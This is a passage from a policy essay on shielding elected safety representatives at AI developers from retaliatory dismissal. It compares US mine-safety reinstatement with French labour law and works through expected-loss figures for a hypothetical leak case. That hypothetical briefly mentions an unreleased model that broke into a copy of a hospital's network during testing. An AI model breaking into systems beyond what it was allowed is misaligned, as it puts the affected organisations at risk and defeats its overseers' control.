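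The test is deliberately easy to pass. The judge decides only whether the complaint appears to have some merit, not which witnesses are telling the truth. In 1990 a federal appeals court upheld this approach in a case brought by the coal company Jim Walter Resources. The court reasoned that Congress had meant employers to carry more of the risk of a mistake, and that a mistaken reinstatement costs them little because they get the miner's work in return for the wages.

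The Department of Labor applied for a few dozen of these orders a year in the early 2010s, in an industry with more than 300,000 workers. The number may be this small because the prospect of an order deters some dismissals, but also because miners don't know about the procedure or don't want to go back to a hostile foreman. Many cases end in "economic reinstatement", in which the operator pays the miner to stay at home.

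The scheme has two other gaps. Only the department can apply for temporary reinstatement, so a miner whom it turns down must pursue the case without a job. Two federal appeals courts ruled in 2012 that the reinstatement ends if the department's full investigation finds no violation, even if the miner continues the case alone.

For a safety representative at an AI developer, the low threshold for reinstatement is the part of the American miners' system most worth copying. A judge can restore a miner's job on a plausible complaint and leave the difficult questions for later, while a French inspector has to reach a view on the whole case before the employer can dismiss a representative. But under the American system the dismissal comes first, and even 27 days is too long to wait when a release is due that week. Economic reinstatement would also be of little use to the employees who elected the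 representative, because they need someone with access to the test log.

### A representative accused of leaking secrets

The reasoning in the Jim Walter case applies less well to someone who may have disclosed a company's secrets and could do so again than to a miner, who can go back to digging coal while being kept away from explosives.

Suppose a newspaper publishes part of a confidential file describing how an unreleased model broke into a copy of a hospital's network. The security engineer who represents the evaluators had opened the file two days earlier. The company asks for permission to dismiss the engineer, who denies leaking the file.

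If the authority wrongly blocks the dismissal, a leaker can still copy more files, perhaps including the model's weights. If it wrongly allows the dismissal, an innocent person loses a job, the evaluators lose their representative, and everyone else at the company learns that an accusation is enough to remove a critic. The table uses invented severity scores for these mistakes, with a repeated leak counted as three times as bad as a wrongful dismissal.

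| What the authority does | Cost if the engineer leaked the file | Cost if somebody else did |
|---|---|---|
| Allows the dismissal | 0 | 10 |
| Blocks it and restores full access | 30 | 0 |
| Keeps the engineer suspended on full pay | 1 | 4 |

Let p be the probability that the engineer leaked the file. The expected harm is 10(1 − p) from allowing the dismissal and 30p from restoring full access. If these are the only two choices, the authority should allow the dismissal whenever p is above 25%. It would then allow the dismissal of some people who were probably innocent, because another leak would be so harmful.

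Paid suspension has an expected loss of p + 4(1 − p), where p is the probability that the engineer leaked the file. This is lower than the expected loss from dismissal or a return to work when p is between about 12% and 86%. If thirteen people opened the file and nothing else points to the engineer, p is about 8% and the engineer should go back to work. If only the engineer and one other person printed it, p is about 50% and suspension is best while the inquiry continues. Messages to the journalist on the engineer's work phone might raise p to 95%, which would justify dismissal.

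The result depends on what the suspension interrupts. In the week of a disputed release, suspending an innocent engineer could do almost as much harm as dismissing them. If that harm rises from 4 to 9, suspension is the best choice only when p is between about 24% and 50%. A company could therefore gain a lot by making a weak accusation at the right moment.

The remedy is to let an alternate take over the same day, with the same access to files. If the engineer had already questioned the release, the company should also have to delay it until the alternate has read the correspondence. French courts let suspended representatives continue their duties and enter the premises, which goes too far for someone accused of leaking. The engineer could still talk to colleagues and attend meetings with management, but only the alternate could open confidential files. The suspension should be on full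 pay, because someone without a salary is easier to push into signing an exit agreement. In France, a suspension for serious misconduct is normally unpaid unless the inspector refuses the dismissal.

If the engineer did pass on the file, the authority still has to ask who received it. It should refuse the dismissal if the file went to a regulator entitled to see it, and approve the dismissal if the file went to a rival.

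The company may not want to show the engineer its evidence, because access records reveal how its security team detects intruders. In British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can see secret evidence and challenge it on the person's behalf. That would work here, provided the engineer was told enough about the accusation to answer it. "You opened this file at 9.14 on Saturday and copied it to a private account" would be enough, and the company would not have to explain how it knew.

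### Political pressure on the authority

Governments also want military systems, investment and tax revenue from AI developers. If a developer tries to dismiss a representative who questioned a model built for the armed forces, the official who rules on the dismissal could answer to a minister who ordered that model.

France has had such disputes in older industries. In October 2015, during a protest over job cuts at Air France, a crowd tore the shirts off two executives. The prime minister, Manuel Valls, publicly called those responsible thugs. An inspector refused to approve the dismissal of one of the accused, a union representative, but the labour minister overruled the inspector in August 2016. She may have been right about the facts, but the government had already taken a side, and the state was a large shareholder in the airline.

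Inspectors can come under pressure themselves. In April 2020 the labour ministry suspended Anthony Smith, an inspector who had pressed a home-care employer to give its staff masks during the pandemic. A court annulled his punishment, but he had to wait more than two years for the ruling. In a more recent written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the labour minister noted that French law and the country's international commitments guarantee inspectors' independence.

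A legislature could reduce the danger by giving the deciding officials fixed terms, making them publish their reasons and sending appeals to a judge instead of a minister. In the United States, fixed terms may not be enough. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board before her term ended, which left the board with too few members to decide cases. An arbitrator named in a private contract would be safer from dismissal by a president, but not from pressure from a company that depends on government contracts.

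The rule on silence matters a great deal if a government leaves the authority short of staff. When the American labour board cannot act, a dismissed employee stays dismissed. Under the French rule, an inspector's silence counts as refusing the dismissal, so the representative would keep the job and the company would have a reason to lobby for a working authority. But the company also could not dismiss a real spy while the authority had no members. The law could let the company go to court after two weeks without an answer and keep the representative on paid suspension until the judge rules.
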